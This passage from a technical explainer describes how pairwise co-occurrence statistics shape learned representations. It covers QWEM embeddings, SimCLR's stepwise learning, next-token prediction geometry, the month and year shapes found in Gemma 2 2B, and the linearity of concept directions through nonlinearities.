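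A QWEM also gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence, while a language model adjusts its internal vectors to the context. A QWEM has no layers of nonlinear processing, and the experiments were small by current standards. The model uses the same vectors for centre words and neighbours, which rules out negative eigenvalues. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) partly lifts this last restriction by analyzing separate vectors under a special starting condition, in which one set is a rotated copy of the other. The model then learns the eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value, whether positive or negative.

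### Stepwise learning in image models

The method extends more readily to other algorithms that compare pairs. SimCLR, introduced in 2020, trains a deep network on images without labels. It makes two altered copies of a picture, by cropping or recolouring for example, and pulls their vectors together while pushing apart the vectors of different pictures. For large batches, and with its scale parameter set to 1, the start of the Taylor series of its loss is

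$$
\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(i,j)\sim P_{ij}}\left[-x\right]+\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{i\sim P_i,\;j\sim P_j}\left[x+\tfrac12x^2\right]
$$

where $x$ is the inner product of two image vectors. Completing the square gives the target $(P_{ij}-P_iP_j)/(P_iP_j)$, with weight $P_iP_j$ on each pair. Since the weight is a product of one factor per image, this is one of the cases with a known solution.

Simon and colleagues reported in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) that image models trained with SimCLR from small starting weights learn in separate steps, but they had no explanation for the steps in that case. The expansion explains them by turning training from a small start into matrix factorization, which proceeds in steps. For this, Karkada and colleagues assume that the network's output is close to linear in its weights, which is a strong assumption for a deep network. They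 add that exact learning curves may also require uncorrelated input data, and raw image data is correlated.

### Evidence from language models

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, applied a similar analysis to next-token prediction. They flattened the many-index table into an ordinary matrix with one row per word and one column per context. They set each entry to 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise, then subtracted each column's average. To make the problem solvable, they assumed the network can give each context any vector, which removes the architecture from the analysis. The trained vectors then line up with the matrix's singular vectors, the counterpart of eigenvectors for a matrix that isn't symmetric. With squared error in place of the usual loss, each direction appears at a time inversely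 proportional to its singular value, as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues.

They trained a two-layer transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on sentences like "The organism that grows roots is" followed by a plant. Within 20 passes through the data (epochs), it separated animals from plants, and between epochs 40 and 200 it learned finer classes such as "lives in water". This order agrees with the theory, though the data was built to have such a hierarchy.

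In ordinary text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that single directions usually had no clear meaning. They used samples of Wikipedia text and children's stories, with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts. Recognizable groups, such as past-tense verbs or months, emerged only when they combined the signs of five to seven directions. They found similar groups in the word vectors of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. But the full matrix for GPT-2's training text required too much computation, so they couldn't check whether the model's vectors match the predicted ones. Their theory also requires at least as many dimensions as words, and practical models have far fewer.

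Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues made a sharper comparison with a language model, using concepts that vary continuously. They found that how often two months co-occur depends mainly on the time between them, so January relates to March much as June does to August. A table with this symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors. If $x$ is the time of year, running from −1 to 1, a month's vector is proportional to

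$$
\left(a_1\cos\pi x,\;a_1\sin\pi x,\;a_2\cos2\pi x,\;a_2\sin2\pi x,\;\ldots\right),\qquad a_n\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}
$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off with time. The first two coordinates put the months on a circle. For $\sigma=1$, the amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15, so the faster waves add progressively smaller ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, and for them the theory gives an open, rippled curve. Neither shape is a single direction, but a linear probe can still recover the date from the waves, with an error that shrinks as it uses more of them.

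The team used Wikipedia to estimate the rate of fall-off, then compared the predicted shapes with the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google language model with two billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month, and took the vector at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years a curve, as predicted. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main directions varied slowly across the map, but the team first had to discard one direction that reflected the number of tokens in a state's name.

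This is the best evidence so far that pair statistics influence what a language model learns, but it shows only that the shapes match. In a more demanding experiment, done only on word embeddings, the team reset all co-occurrences between months to chance level. The circle survived in 1,000 dimensions because seasonal words like "ski" still carried the information. Nobody has repeated this with a language model by removing sentences where months occur together from its training data. In Gemma, the months also become more circular from one layer to the next when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, which cannot happen with fixed word vectors.

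Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, addressed the missing layers and nonlinearities. They studied networks that learn about objects with two attributes, shape and colour, and measured whether the direction from circle to square is the same for red objects as for blue ones. Their score is the cosine between the two directions, the same quantity as in the last column of the table above. For a linear network with one hidden layer, its final value is

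$$
\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}
$$

where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the strength of the shape–colour product relative to shape alone, in the inputs and in the training targets. If both are 0.25, the final cosine is 0.6. When the product of $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ is below 1, a network that starts with a lower cosine overshoots this value before settling, and with very small starting weights it comes close to 1 and stays there for a long time. So stopping early can give straighter concept directions than training to the end.

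For two common nonlinearities, Yang and colleagues proved that in very wide networks the cosine after the nonlinearity is never larger in magnitude than the cosine just before it. They tested the idea on Gemma 4 E2B, a newer open Google model, by replacing one nonlinearity with a function that leaves its input unchanged. The test used 18 bilingual concepts with 80 word pairs each, such as "man" and "hombre" for English to Spanish. The directions became more parallel for all 18 concepts, and linear probes generalized as well or better for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point. This supports the law about nonlinearities in a finished model. Their evidence on training comes from small image networks, which agreed with the theory qualitatively.
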